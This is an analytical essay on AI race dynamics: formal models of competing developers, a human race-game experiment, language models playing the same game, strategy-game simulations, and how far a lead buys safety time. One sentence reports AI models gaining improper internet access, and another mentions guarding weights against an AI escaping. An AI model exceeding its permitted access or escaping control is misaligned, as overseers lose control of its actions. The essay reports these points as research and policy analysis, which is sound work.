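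Two cases, each with two teams, show both possibilities. Each team's capability is a random number between zero and some maximum. Raising the maximum makes capability matter more relative to corner-cutting in deciding who wins.

| Enmity | Maximum capability | Chance of disaster if teams know nothing | If each knows its own capability | If each knows both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
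| 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

If teams know only their own capability, only the weak ones skimp on safety. A weak team wins only when its rival is also weak, which is rare when capabilities vary widely. If teams know each other's capabilities too, the danger comes from close races, whether both teams are strong or both are weak. But when enmity between the teams is low, even a modest gap is enough for full safety, and it then helps if both teams can see the gap.

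Adding teams makes public knowledge more dangerous, because the top two of five teams are usually closer together than the only two teams in a race. In the first case in the table, going from two teams to five raises the chance of disaster from 42 to 67 percent.

The ignorance that makes everyone safe fairly described AI research in 2013, when nobody knew how hard the problem was. It doesn't describe 2026, when several organisations publish how many months apart the rivals are. The useful comparison now is between rivals who can see each other's progress and rivals who can see only their own. The certainty of the 2013 race matters a great deal to that comparison.

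Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, replaced this certainty with luck. In their version, a competitor's performance is still its capability minus its safety, but its chance of winning is

1 / (1 + exp(−*m* × performance lead)),

where *m* is the decisiveness of the race. With a performance lead of 0.3, a competitor wins 57 percent of the time if *m* is 1 and 95 percent of the time if *m* is 10. As *m* grows without limit, the leader always wins and the 2013 formula returns.

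Luck makes the race safer under most of the values Emery-Xu and colleagues tried, because giving up safety no longer gains a competitor much. Luck also changes the result about information, since they found that public knowledge of capabilities is more dangerous than private knowledge only when decisiveness is high. In their main example, with an enmity of 0.9, public knowledge becomes more dangerous once *m* reaches about 6. They expect decisiveness to be low early in a technology's development, when nobody is sure which methods will work, and high near the end. If they are right, publishing who is ahead makes the race safer early on but more dangerous near the end.

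The best historical case offered for openness is the missile race of the late 1950s. Soviet leaders boasted about missiles they didn't have, and the US Air Force believed the Soviet Union was far ahead. The United States rushed to catch up, and by 1961 it had 40 intercontinental missiles to the Soviet Union's four. This shows that a false belief about being behind can speed up a race. The case is weaker evidence for the model's central claim, since a count of missiles doesn't show whether anyone built them less carefully.

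### Two firms that can slow down

In these models, competitors choose their safety level once, and then the race ends. Real competitors can slow down, see how their rivals respond, and speed up again. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can do this. At every moment, each firm chooses a development speed between 0 and 1. Safety knowledge advances at a fixed speed *g* below 1, whatever the firms do.

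A disaster cannot happen while the more capable firm stays at or below the safety threshold. Once that firm exceeds the threshold, a disaster can happen at any moment, and its likelihood per unit of time can rise with the distance from the threshold. A disaster permanently ends both firms' profits. Until then, each firm's profits rise with its own capability, at a rate α, and fall with its rival's, at a smaller rate β.

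The outcome depends on how the hazard compares with what a firm gains by racing. Suppose the hazard is the same at any distance above the threshold. In a made-up example, a firm at full speed raises its own profits by 60 percent a year and lowers its rival's by 40 percent, and safety moves at half of full speed.

- *Below a hazard of 10 percent a year, only racing is an equilibrium.* If both firms race, each one's profits grow by 20 percent a year, compared with 10 percent if both keep to safety's pace. The extra 10 points are worth more than the risk.
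- *Between 10 and 30 percent, either racing or pacing is an equilibrium.* Both firms would be better off pacing, but each will race if it expects the other to race regardless.
- *Above 30 percent, only pacing is.* A leader that slows to safety's pace gives up half of its own 60 percent growth. Avoiding the risk is worth more than those 30 points, even if the rival never slows down.

In general, the lower boundary is (1 − *g*)(α − β) and the upper one is (1 − *g*)α. Faster safety research lowers both, because firms then give up less growth by keeping to its pace. If safety research moved at 80 percent of full speed instead of half, the lower boundary would fall from 10 to 4 percent and the upper one from 30 to 12 percent.

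This is the shared-hazard argument for restraint. The firms in the model ignore harm to the public, but a disaster would ruin them too, so they slow down when it becomes likely enough. Restraint can fail in the middle region. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, a leader facing a rival determined to race earns only about 1.5 percent less by slowing down than by racing, but that difference is enough to make it race. Two firms that both want to pace can therefore keep racing because each expects the other to race.

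*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches nearly the opposite conclusion about a race to AGI. In its model, each rival faces the same risk of catastrophe whether it races or slows down, so the risk cancels out and only the fear that the other will get there first affects the choice. The shared-hazard argument works only if a competitor can lower its own risk by slowing down. A government convinced that its rival will build the same dangerous system a month later has little reason to think that slowing down would make it safer.

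#### What the leader and the follower do

When the two firms are pacing, the follower develops at full speed until it catches up. It can do this without endangering anyone because, in this model, only the most capable AI creates risk. If the leader is at the safety threshold, it develops only as fast as safety improves and lets its lead shrink. If it is somewhat above the threshold, it may race a little further before it pauses. Once the firms are level at the threshold, both develop only as fast as safety improves. If safety is too far behind, though, the leader never pauses, because it would lose too much by waiting.

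A larger lead can also stop the leader from waiting. Keep the same made-up numbers, with a hazard of 20 percent a year, and suppose the leader discounts future profits at 30 percent a year. If it is at the threshold and races forever, its expected future profits are worth 3.3 times what it earns now in a year. If it waits for the follower, Fudenberg and Koh's formulas make them worth

2.5 + 2.5 × exp(−0.4*T*),

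where *T* is the number of years the follower needs to catch up. The follower gains half a year of progress on the leader every year, so a one-year gap takes two years to close and a two-year gap takes four.

| Leader's lead, in years of full-speed work | Value of waiting | Value of racing | What the leader does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.6 | 3.3 | Waits |
| 2 | 3.0 | 3.3 | Races |

The leader waits for a rival up to about 1.4 years behind, but not for one further back, because its profits would fall for years while that rival caught up. At a hazard of 12 percent, it would wait only if the gap were less than about three months. Above 30 percent, it would wait however far behind the rival was. So in the middle region, where firms could either race or wait, a big lead gives the leader a reason to keep racing, whereas in the 2013 model the same lead would have let it slow down.

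#### Capabilities that nobody else can see

So far each firm has been able to see the other's progress immediately. Fudenberg and Koh also looked at firms that develop models internally and reveal them only on release, after a delay *L*. A firm that secretly returns to full speed then gains a lead of (1 − *g*)*L* before its rival finds out. If safety moves at half of full speed (*g* = 1/2), a one-year delay gives a six-month lead. The rival can race in response, but it can't erase that lead, so a longer delay increases the benefit of cheating.

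The firms can tolerate more secrecy when the danger is greater. With the same numbers as before and a hazard of 20 percent a year, pacing survives a delay of up to 2.9 years. At 12 percent, it survives a delay of only about six months. Above 30 percent, it survives any delay, and below 10 percent, the firms don't pace even without a delay.

Outsiders can measure the gap between released systems but not the gap between laboratories, and this result is a reason to worry about that. The model probably understates the problem. In the model, a hidden system earns nothing and does nothing until its release, whereas a real company can use an unreleased system to build the next one. But a hidden system in the model also poses no danger before release, and a company that knew its unreleased system was dangerous would have another reason to be careful.

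### Eighteen months or sixty-nine

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models the same conflict and adds dates, whereas Fudenberg and Koh don't try to estimate how fast AI companies are racing. The model has three companies and covers the period between an AI that automates machine-learning engineering and one that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each company chooses what share of its compute to spend on making its AI more capable. Safety research continues in the meantime, so a slower company reaches each level of capability with more safety knowledge. A catastrophe at any company destroys the prospects of all three.

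When the three companies race, they spend 50 percent of their compute on capability research, the period lasts 18 months, and the chance of catastrophe is 75 percent. If they all followed the single rule that is best for them as a group, the period would last 69 months and the chance of catastrophe would be 6 percent.

Gan describes the inputs as illustrative. The 18 months and the 75 percent come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, and Gan adjusted the strength of the competition until racing companies chose the 50 percent. Of these figures, only the 69 months and the 6 percent are results, and they require companies to cut capability research to 0.06 percent of their compute, which is close to stopping. If the rule could delay the end of the period by no more than a year, its best outcome would be 30 months and a 47 percent chance of catastrophe.

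#### The contest and the shared hazard

In this model, companies race for two reasons besides ordinary impatience. The first is that a company that arrives earlier is more likely to win a commercial prize. A year's head start multiplies its odds against a rival by 2.5. The second is that each company counts only a third of the danger its own speed creates, because the other two bear the rest.

Gan measures the combined effect by how much a month's delay must reduce the cumulative hazard before a company will accept it. Under the common rule, the required reduction is 0.25 percentage points, enough to offset a month of impatience. For a racing company, it is 8.25 points. The company counts only a third of the danger, which triples the required reduction to 0.75 points, and the contest adds the other 7.5.

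That makes the contest look like nearly the whole problem, but the chance of catastrophe is harder to divide up.

| What drives the companies | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| The contest, and counting only a third of the danger | 75% |
| Counting only a third of the danger, with no contest | 12% |
| The contest, with each company counting all the danger it creates | 33% |
| Neither (the common rule) | 6% |

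Removing the contest first cuts the risk from 75 to 12 percent, which is 91 percent of the reduction the common rule would achieve. If companies already counted all of the danger, removing the contest would cut the risk only from 33 to 6 percent, or 39 percent of that reduction. The two shares average 65 percent. The order matters because the two causes multiply each other. A company that ignores most of the danger responds far more strongly to a prize. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25 percent instead of 75, the contest's average share falls to 44 percent. Because the share varies this much, Gan does not show that commercial rivalry causes 90 percent of the risk.

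#### If everyone published everything

Gan's most surprising result is that under an ideal form of open source, where every company immediately publishes all its capability findings, the three companies slow down to the pace of the common rule even without that rule.

No company can get ahead, so there is no contest. If one of three companies does a little more research, it brings everyone's arrival forward by a third as much as if all three did, and raises the shared danger by a third as much. The company therefore faces the same trade-off between time and danger as the whole industry.

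Releasing an open-weight model falls far short of this. A company that publishes a model months after building it has kept its head start for those months, and it may never publish how it made the model. Private research would also restart the competition, and foreign rivals could read anything the companies published. Still, Gan's result shows that a race with no lead can be the safest kind. Equal competitors in the 2013 model give up all safety because a tiny sacrifice of it wins everything, while in Gan's ideal case no such sacrifice can win anything.

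#### More companies and one careful company

The number of competitors matters as well as the size of the lead. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, modelled an industry with a fixed pool of resources to divide between speed and safety. In their model, splitting the industry among more firms moves resources from safety to speed. Above a critical number of firms, they keep racing even though they expect AGI to do them more harm than good.

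Executives who warn about extinction while spending billions on AI could be acting rationally. Dziuda argues in UChicago Harris (2026) that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it took part in the race, so it "may as well participate" and hope to win. The executives could also be exaggerating the danger or the likely profits, and the model gives no way to tell which explanation is right.

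The two papers differ over what one careful company can achieve. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues expect rivals to slow down if a firm can credibly commit to doing so. In Gan's model, if one company slows to the pace set by the common rule, the other two cut their research only from 50 to 35 percent of compute, and the chance of catastrophe falls to 57 percent. That reduction in risk is about a quarter of what the rule would achieve if it bound everyone. By similar reasoning, Gan expects that September's White House accord, which asks for safety audits but doesn't limit speed, won't slow the race.

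### Whether a larger lead is safer

The models give different answers about the size of a lead.

| Model | Effect of a larger lead | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Armstrong and colleagues | Safer, until the gap equals enmity | The rival would have to give up too much safety to win |
| Emery-Xu and colleagues | Usually safer if both sides can see it | The side that is behind competes less |
| *Safety Not Guaranteed* | Safer or more dangerous, depending on enmity and the follower's ability | A capable follower that hates losing will gamble |
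| Fudenberg and Koh | More dangerous in some cases | Waiting for a distant follower costs the leader too much |
| Gan | None, because the companies are identical | |

Stafford, Trager and Dafoe's *Safety Not Guaranteed* (2022) contradicts the 2013 formula most directly. In its model, competitors can use a risky technology now or wait until they understand it better. If they are only moderately hostile, or if the follower is too weak to have much hope of winning, the follower holds back unless it catches up, so a lead keeps everyone safer. But a highly hostile follower that is fairly close behind will gamble on winning by cutting corners. If it catches up, it no longer needs to gamble, so the shared risk falls.

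At high enmity, widening a small lead makes the race safer in the 2013 model and more dangerous in *Safety Not Guaranteed*. The models differ in what a follower can do. In the 2013 model, a follower can win only by matching the leader's score, and the leader has already chosen a safety level that makes this pointless. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, the follower can move first with a version of the technology that it doesn't fully understand. The second assumption seems closer to AI, since a company can release or use a model without finishing its safety tests. It also fits the laboratory evidence in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), where players who fell behind chose the unsafe option more often.

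In the contest between the United States and China, this would make a middling lead the most dangerous kind. China is capable and only months behind, and the two governments are on poor terms. An American lead large enough to make China give up might be safe, and so might a tie. A lead that leaves China desperate but still hopeful of catching up might not be. How many months such a lead would be depends on how the Chinese government sees its chances.

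A large lead protects people much less if the follower's AI can also cause a disaster. The 2013 formula includes only the winner's safety. With a gap of 0.3 and an enmity of 0.5, the winner's safety is 0.6 and the loser's is 0.3. If both systems mattered equally and neither team changed its plans, the average safety would be 0.45. Emery-Xu and colleagues found that the teams would take fewer precautions in this case, because each benefits less from its own precautions when the other's carelessness can still harm it.

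Safety research alone doesn't guarantee safety, because competitors can respond to a safer technology by taking more risk with it. *Safety Not Guaranteed* finds that this response can cancel or even reverse the benefit. The response is milder in Gan's model. If every company had to raise its safety research from 5 to 25 percent of its compute, the companies would race faster, but the chance of catastrophe would still fall from 75 to 54 percent. The common rule lowers the chance much further, to 6 percent with the original amount of safety research and 4 percent with the larger amount.

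### What the models leave out

None of the models covers a leader whose progress partly spreads to rivals, as happens in practice through distillation and copied methods. Gan covers the extreme case in which everyone shares everything, and Emery-Xu and colleagues list spying as a topic for future work. If progress partly spreads, the leader would gain less by racing than the models assume, and lose less by pausing.

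The models also treat competition between companies and competition between states as separate games. Gan's common rule binds three companies and leaves out foreign rivals. Fudenberg and Koh write about two firms and suggest that their results might also apply to the United States and China. None of these papers models an American company competing with American and Chinese rivals at the same time.

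In the formal models, a disaster comes without warning and all competitors lose everything, but real accidents can be small enough to learn from. OpenAI, for example, paused training in September after its AI models got improper access to the internet, though the incident was not a disaster on that scale. If small accidents usually come first, competitors might slow down in time, even in cases where the formal models predict they would keep racing. But they might also get used to accidents they survive.

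Perhaps the most important omission is disagreement about the danger. Fudenberg and Koh's model assumes that both firms know the hazard, but one company's leaders may think it is 5 percent a year while another's think it is 35 percent. With the numbers used earlier, the worried firm would keep to the safety threshold whatever its rival did, and the unworried firm would race past the threshold. The unworried firm would then have the most capable AI, and its speed would determine the risk for both.

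## How people and AI models behave when ahead or behind

The formal models reach different conclusions about lead size partly because they make different assumptions about what a follower will do. To see how real people behave, Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han had 338 people play a race game in pairs for small sums of money. They reported the experiment in July 2026 in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*. A second team gave the same game to language models, and a third spent four years watching people play a much longer strategy game about AI.

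### Where the game comes from

The experiment's game comes from a model that Han, Pereira and colleagues published in *To regulate or not* (2019). Competitors in the model develop AI either safely or unsafely. Unsafe development is faster but risks a setback that wipes out the competitor's earnings. The model is evolutionary, meaning that simulated competitors tend to copy whoever earns more rather than work out their best move, so profitable strategies spread. Some competitors always play Safe, some always play Unsafe, and some start Safe and then copy their rival's last move.

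Suppose that the final prize matters far more than any income along the way, and that Unsafe development is 1.5 times as fast. The model then has three zones:

- *Setback risk below 33 percent.* Unsafe play spreads, and the competitors are better off for it.
- *Between 33 and 78 percent.* Unsafe play still spreads, but the competitors would all be better off playing Safe.
- *Above 78 percent.* Safe play spreads.

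The upper boundary is high because Unsafe play wins much more than Safe play. Unsafe play takes the whole prize against a Safe rival and half against an Unsafe one, while Safe play takes half against a Safe rival and nothing against an Unsafe one. If both kinds of rival are equally likely, Unsafe play wins three times as much on average and 1.5 times as fast, so it is 4.5 times as rewarding. Only a risk above 78 percent outweighs that advantage. With five competitors the boundary rises to 94 percent, because it is more likely that at least one of them will play Unsafe and win.

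These zones are based only on what the competitors earn, so the first could still be terrible for everybody else. They also depend on the assumption that every competitor faces the same kind of rivals. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues, 2020) found much less unsafe play when a few competitors had many more rivals than the rest.

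### The experiment

Fernández Domingos and Han recruited people online to play companies in a two-player technology race. In every round, both players chose Safe or Unsafe at the same time. Safe moved a player forward by 1 step and Unsafe by 1.5. If both chose Safe, each earned 1 unit for the round, and if both chose Unsafe, each earned 2. If they chose differently, the Unsafe player earned 2.4 and the Safe player 0.6. Between rounds, each player could see the other's last move, progress and accumulated risk.

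The race lasted at least five rounds, and after that each round had a 20 percent chance of being the last. Whoever was in front at the end won 100 units, and players who tied split them. The winner then risked losing everything earned in the race, while the loser faced no risk. The chance of this setback was the share of rounds in which the winner had played Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group. For example, a winner who played Unsafe in half the rounds under a 60 percent maximum had a 30 percent chance of a setback.

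The average race should last nine rounds, which gives these expected earnings:

| Player's strategy and rival's strategy | Maximum risk 10% | 60% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always Safe, rival always Safe | 59 | 59 | 59 |
| Always Unsafe, rival always Unsafe | 61 | 27 | 7 |
| Always Unsafe, rival always Safe | 109 | 49 | 12 |
| Always Safe, rival always Unsafe | 5 | 5 | 5 |

At the two higher risk levels, a pair does much better if both always play Safe. But this is hard to sustain, because a single Unsafe move against a rival who always plays Safe wins the race by half a step. In a nine-round race with a maximum setback risk of 60 percent, that one move carries a risk of less than 7 percent.

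#### What the researchers predicted

Fernández Domingos and Han registered their main hypotheses before collecting data, and the results did not support them. They expected people to play Safe more often under a 90 percent maximum than under a 60 percent one, but both groups played Unsafe about 56 percent of the time. They also expected people's taste for risk to affect how they raced, so they had each player choose one of six coin-flip gambles before the race. That choice did not predict how the player raced.

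The researchers added the 10 percent group only after seeing these results. That group played Unsafe 64 percent of the time, a statistically significant difference in a simple comparison. But they recruited it months later and from a different mix of countries. About 69 percent of its members were South African, compared with 23 percent in the 60 percent group. In regressions that adjust for nationality, age and sex, the difference is no longer significant.

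#### What they found afterwards

The findings about rivals and race position come from exploratory analysis, meaning the researchers looked for patterns after collecting the data. The clearest pattern is that players copied their rivals. If a player's rival had just played Unsafe, the player's odds of playing Unsafe were 1.8 to 2.4 times as high, depending on the statistical model. Someone who would otherwise have played Unsafe half the time would then do so 65 to 70 percent of the time.

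The evidence that being ahead makes people more careful is weaker. In the fullest regression model, each step of lead multiplies the odds of playing Unsafe by 0.74, but only when both players had just played Safe. Without a control for the player's first move, the figure is 0.79 and no longer statistically significant. In simpler models that ignore the combination of moves the players had just made, players who are ahead take slightly more risk.

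Adding up the coefficients in the fullest specification shows why the sign can flip:

| What happened in the previous round | Effect of one more step of lead on the odds of playing Unsafe |
|---|---|
| Both played Safe | × 0.74 |
| Only the rival played Unsafe | × 0.92 |
| Only the player played Unsafe | × 1.19 |
| Both played Unsafe | × 1.23 |

People who had just played Unsafe were more likely to play it again if they were ahead. In this game, the only way to get ahead is to play Unsafe more often than the rival, so the leaders include many people who like playing Unsafe. The pattern therefore doesn't necessarily mean that being ahead made people reckless.

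Fernández Domingos and Han's preregistered analysis allows for some pairs being more reckless than others throughout the race. In that analysis, a rival's Unsafe move raises a player's odds of playing Unsafe by only a third, and both that effect and the effect of being ahead narrowly miss statistical significance. I would trust the finding that players copy their rivals, which also appears in many experiments with other repeated games. The word "Drives" in the paper's title is too strong for the evidence on falling behind.

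### What this implies for the size of a lead

Suppose the odds ratio of 0.74 is right, and two tied players who have just played Safe would each play Unsafe half the time. A one-step lead would lower the leader's chance of playing Unsafe to 43 percent and raise the follower's to 57 percent. The average would still be 50 percent, so the lead would shift risk-taking from the leader to the follower without reducing the total.

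That helps if only the winner's system can do damage, as Armstrong and colleagues assume, but not if either system could cause a catastrophe.

The leader may also play Unsafe. Once the follower has done so, the same coefficients put the leader's chance of playing Unsafe at 63 percent, which is higher than if the two had been level and both had just played Safe. A one-step lead is much too small to offset the tendency to copy the other player's last move. A larger lead might be enough, but the experiment can't show this because getting one step ahead takes two extra Unsafe moves, so large gaps were rare. The researchers also fitted a straight line to the effect of distance, which can't show whether a follower who is hopelessly behind gives up, as *Safety Not Guaranteed* predicts for weak followers.

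Followers may also take risks because Unsafe pays more in every round and a player who loses the race never faces the setback. A player who expects to lose therefore gains by playing Unsafe, even without any fear of falling behind. Under a 90 percent maximum, losing can even be the better plan. Against a rival who always plays Unsafe, a player who stays half a step behind by playing Safe once and Unsafe afterwards can expect about 17 units, compared with 7 for drawing level. A real company that is behind in AI doesn't have this protection, because its own unsafe system can still ruin it.

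A better test would give a randomly chosen player a head start and vary the size of that lead, so that players would not be ahead because they had already chosen to take risks.

### Language models in the same game

*Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Dao-Sy and colleagues, August 2026) tested seven language models in the same race. Fernández Domingos and Han worked on both studies, so this one extends their earlier research and is not an independent check. Each model played 30 two-player races, giving 60 records per model to compare with 340 from the human experiment. Most of the seven were small, cheap models rather than the best available.

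| Player | Unsafe moves in the first five rounds | Best predictor of the next move |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 17% | Gap in the race |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 22% | Rival's last move |
| Claude Opus 5 | 33% | Maximum risk |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 54% | Nothing stands out |
| People | 56% | Rival's last move |
| Three Gemini Flash models | 73–83% | Maximum risk for two, rival's last move for one |

GPT-5.4-nano behaved most like people on average, but it didn't race like them, since its rival's last move hardly helped to predict its next one. Claude Opus 5 played Unsafe almost every time when the maximum risk was low and almost never when it was high. Two players trying to maximize their combined earnings would do roughly the same. Claude Opus 5 was also far more sensitive to risk than people were.

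The models' play was also much less varied than people's. Pham and colleagues used a clustering program to sort the races into eleven common patterns of play. People showed all eleven, while 95 percent of GPT-5-nano's races fell into three. A simulation that replaced human decision-makers with copies of one model would therefore miss most of what people do, even if its average matched theirs.

The models differed in how they responded to being behind. In races with three to five players, GPT-5-nano played Unsafe 20 percent of the time when it was leading or tied for the lead and 33 percent when it was last. GPT-5.4-nano played Unsafe about 85 percent of the time regardless of its position. When the researchers told GPT-5-nano to act as a risk-loving executive, it played Unsafe more often in front (63 percent) than at the back (50 percent). Pham and colleagues suspect the same problem as in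 the human data, that frequent risk-takers end up in the lead.

Changing the instruction from the most cautious executive to the most daring raised Unsafe play by between 50 and 98 percentage points, depending on the model. If a company uses AI agents to help run its research, how it words their instructions could matter more than its place in the race.

The models may not have understood the game. The researchers tested comprehension on only one model, Qwen2.5-7B, which was not one of the seven. It recalled the rules correctly 97 percent of the time but could work out how a move changed the state of the race only 22 percent of the time. The stronger models probably do better, but nobody tested this. The labels may also have influenced the models' choices, because developers train models to prefer things called "safe".

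### Strategy games about an AI race

The players in these experiments could only choose between two buttons. In Intelligence Rising, a role-playing game about the race to very powerful AI, a team that is behind can also spy, negotiate, steal or go to war. Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues ran 43 games between September 2020 and July 2024, nearly 200 hours of play, and drew lessons from them in *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024).

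Most games had 8 to 12 players in four teams, which represented the American and Chinese governments and two technology companies. Each turn, the teams divided their research effort and chose two policy actions, some of them in secret. A facilitator decided the outcomes, often with dice. The players included students, think-tank staff and employees of AI companies, and at least 39 of the 43 games had some players who were working in or training for AI development or governance.

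Several things kept happening:

- In "quite a few games", the side that was behind attacked the leader to stop it from finishing.
- Companies told governments that safety was important but put off their own safety work until the end.
- Teams stole each other's research, which could erase a lead on the last turn.
- Few games produced an agreement to slow down or develop the AI jointly, and in those few somebody often cheated.

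No team delayed the release of its most advanced AI because of an immediate safety concern, even though the facilitator offered that choice in almost every game. Many players knew about AI risk and talked about it while playing. Some groups paused before any team had developed AI that advanced, and the facilitators think those games tended to go better.

A large lead looks more dangerous here than in the two-button experiment, because the follower can respond with force. Gruetzemacher and colleagues became more worried about war. They now think a good outcome often requires an agreement that whoever gets the AI first will let other states keep their independence, which would make losing less frightening.

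But these are the impressions of three people who designed the game, ran it, ruled on the players' moves and wrote the paper, and they acknowledge the problem. They filled in report forms for only 17 of the 43 games, and they mostly use words such as "often" instead of counts. They also deliberately made companies outpace governments that don't plan ahead, so slow governments are partly an assumption of the game. The rules may also partly explain why teams refused to delay, since a team that waits on the last turn may not get another chance to act.

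The players' backgrounds limit what we can learn about China from the games. Of the 43 games, 21 took place in Britain, seven in the United States, and none in China. The facilitators' report that the Chinese team usually took safety at least as seriously as the American team therefore reflects how mostly Western players imagine the Chinese government would behave. The games are good evidence that informed people can talk themselves into attacking a rival that is ahead or skipping a safety check, but they don't show how likely a government is to do either.

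### Who bears the risk

The biggest difference between the experiment and a real AI race is that a setback in the experiment hurts only the player who took the risk, while an AI catastrophe would also hurt the rival and people outside the race.

People might be more careful if their recklessness could ruin someone else, but sharing the risk makes competitors more cautious in only some of the formal models.

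Han and colleagues simulated a version of this in which an Unsafe competitor's disaster also wiped out some or all of a Safe rival's earnings. When nearly all the payoff came from the final prize, this made little difference, because a Safe competitor who was losing the race had earned hardly anything. When income earned during the race mattered more, Unsafe play became somewhat more common, because playing Safe no longer protected a competitor's earnings.

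Unlike people, though, simulated competitors that copy whoever earns most can't feel bad about harming a rival. They also have nothing substantial at stake, but neither did the people in the experiment, where the whole prize was worth £2. A laboratory can't stage a catastrophe, but an experiment could easily let one player's Unsafe moves put both players' money at risk. Neither Fernández Domingos and Han nor Pham and colleagues have tried that.

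## Whether a lead would be spent on safety

No team in the Intelligence Rising games delayed its most advanced AI over an immediate safety concern. Yet one of the main arguments for a large American lead is that it would let the United States slow down and make its systems safe, which a country with a rival close behind couldn't do. For this to work, the lead has to be big enough to leave time for the safety work, and the people who hold it have to be willing to use it up.

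### Being first and having time to spare

A bigger lead makes a country more likely to finish first and increases its winning margin. The first effect levels off at a much smaller lead than the second.

Suppose a country expects to reach some dangerous level of AI a certain number of months before its rival, but its estimate may be wrong. If the errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of four months, about two thirds of estimates will be within four months of the truth. The country's chances are then:

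| Expected lead at the finish | Chance of finishing first |
|---|---|
| 0 months | 50% |
| 2 months | 69% |
| 6 months | 93% |
| 12 months | 99.9% |
| 18 months | Almost 100% |

A government with a 12-month lead is already nearly certain to win, so it has little reason to extend the lead to 18 months unless it wants the extra six months for safety work.

The table also shows that a country that spends six months of a 12-month lead lowers its chance of finishing first from 99.9 to 93 percent. If it had only six months and spent them all, its chance would fall from 93 to 50 percent. This is the best argument for a wide margin, because the last few months of a long lead add little to a country's chance of finishing first, so it can give them up with little risk.

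### How much time a lead buys

Suppose a rival is now where the leader was six months ago, and that it moves at the leader's old full speed. If the leader stops, the rival draws level in six months, and the leader has gained six months for safety work. If the leader halves its speed instead, the rival takes twelve months to draw level. The leader makes six months' worth of progress in that time, so it reaches that level of capability six months later than it would have at full speed, and gains the same six months for safety work as it would by stopping.

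In general, if the leader slows to a speed *s* and the rival moves at a speed *r*, both as fractions of the leader's old full speed, a lead of *L* months lasts *L*/(*r* − *s*) months and buys

(1 − *s*) × *L*/(*r* − *s*)

extra months. When *r* is 1, this is always *L*. Against a rival that moves at the leader's old full speed, a lead of *L* months therefore buys at most *L* extra months, however the leader slows.

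The result changes if the rival moves at a different speed. This table is for a six-month lead:

| Leader slows to | Rival at 0.8 | Rival at 1 | Rival at 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Lasts 7.5 months, buys 7.5 | Lasts 6, buys 6 | Lasts 5, buys 5 |
| 0.5 | Lasts 20, buys 10 | Lasts 12, buys 6 | Lasts 8.6, buys 4.3 |
| 0.7 | Lasts 60, buys 18 | Lasts 20, buys 6 | Lasts 12, buys 3.6 |

A leader gains more time by slowing down gently than by stopping completely if its rival is slower. If the rival is faster, the leader does best to stop at once, because its lead is shrinking anyway.

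### What copying does to the sum

A rival might slow to 0.8 without choosing to. Suppose its own research would move it at 0.6 of the leader's full speed, and copying adds 0.4 of the leader's current speed. While the leader goes at full speed, the rival does too, and it stays six months behind. When the leader drops to 0.5, copying adds only 0.2 and the rival slows to 0.8. The lead then gives the leader ten extra months. It gives ten at any reduced speed the leader chooses, because the extra time is always 6 divided by 0.6.

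ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* argues that Chinese developers benefit from following American work, as cyclists save energy by riding close behind the leader. It estimates that China is six to seven months behind and would be 13 to 14 months behind without American work to follow. The second figure relies mainly on a calculation by the Institute for Progress that the leading American companies' roughly 16-to-one advantage in compute should give them a lead of about 13 months. The Institute estimated that distillation lets China close half of that gap.

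If copying can bring a follower close to the leader but not past it, these figures suggest a range for how long China would take to catch up after an American stop. It would take six or seven months if China kept its present speed, and 13 or 14 if it had to cover the whole distance through its own work. The actual time is probably in between, because Chinese developers could go on learning for a while from American models already on sale. The evidence on how much China gains from copying is limited.

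Using fewer chips would shorten the American lead by less than one might expect. If 16 times the compute gives a 13-month lead, each doubling gives a little over three months, so American companies could halve their compute and lose about three months. ChinaTalk concludes that such restrictions would use up some, but probably not all, of the American lead.

It also considers a rule requiring companies to hold finished models back longer. If companies waited an extra six months, Chinese developers would lose about six months of new models to learn from, and the gap might hardly change. This would not be pacing, because capabilities inside the American laboratories would keep growing at full speed. The delay would give testers more time with each model before its release, without giving alignment researchers more time before the next one was built.

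American companies are also trying to stop the copying. According to ChinaTalk, Anthropic has early evidence that its new safeguards cut the data distillers collect by 90 to 99 percent, but it expects distillers to find ways around them. If the rival in the example could not copy at all, its speed would stay at 0.6. A leader at half speed would then keep its lead for 60 months and gain 30. Companies probably can't block copying completely, partly because programmers who use a model can see which files it edits and which tests it runs, even when the company hides the model's reasoning.

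### Precautions that cost days

Some safety measures would barely reduce a lead. *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, a post on Scott Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten, estimates the cost of laws such as California's SB 53, which require the biggest developers to publish safety policies and test whether their models could help cause mass casualties.

Alexander allows $25 million for a company's tests, based on two nonprofits that do similar tests on budgets he puts at $5 million and $15 million a year. He guessed that GPT-6 would cost $25 billion to $75 billion to train, so the tests would add about a thousandth to that cost. People who work at AI companies told him that staff, complexity and delay would bring the total closer to 1 percent. He adds another 1 percent for the next round of laws. With 2 percent added, a country that could have trained a model ten times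 as big as its rival's could train one about 9.8 times as big.

Alexander also says that a tenfold advantage in compute is worth one to two years, so his 2 percent comes to three to six days. If the true cost were 10 percent, it would be two to four weeks. By the same conversion, selling China enough chips to cut the American advantage from tenfold to twofold would shorten the American lead by 8 to 17 months. Alexander finds it odd that some people who oppose safety rules for the sake of the race support those sales.

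Some safety rules might even lengthen the lead. SB 53 makes companies report how they protect their models' weights, and the protections that stop an AI from escaping also stop Chinese spies from stealing it.

This is a good answer, at least for rules of this kind, to Mike Johnson's argument that regulating the companies would make the US lose the race to China. But none of these rules requires a company to slow down, so the estimate is weak evidence about the cost of pacing.

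### What Anthropic wants a lead for

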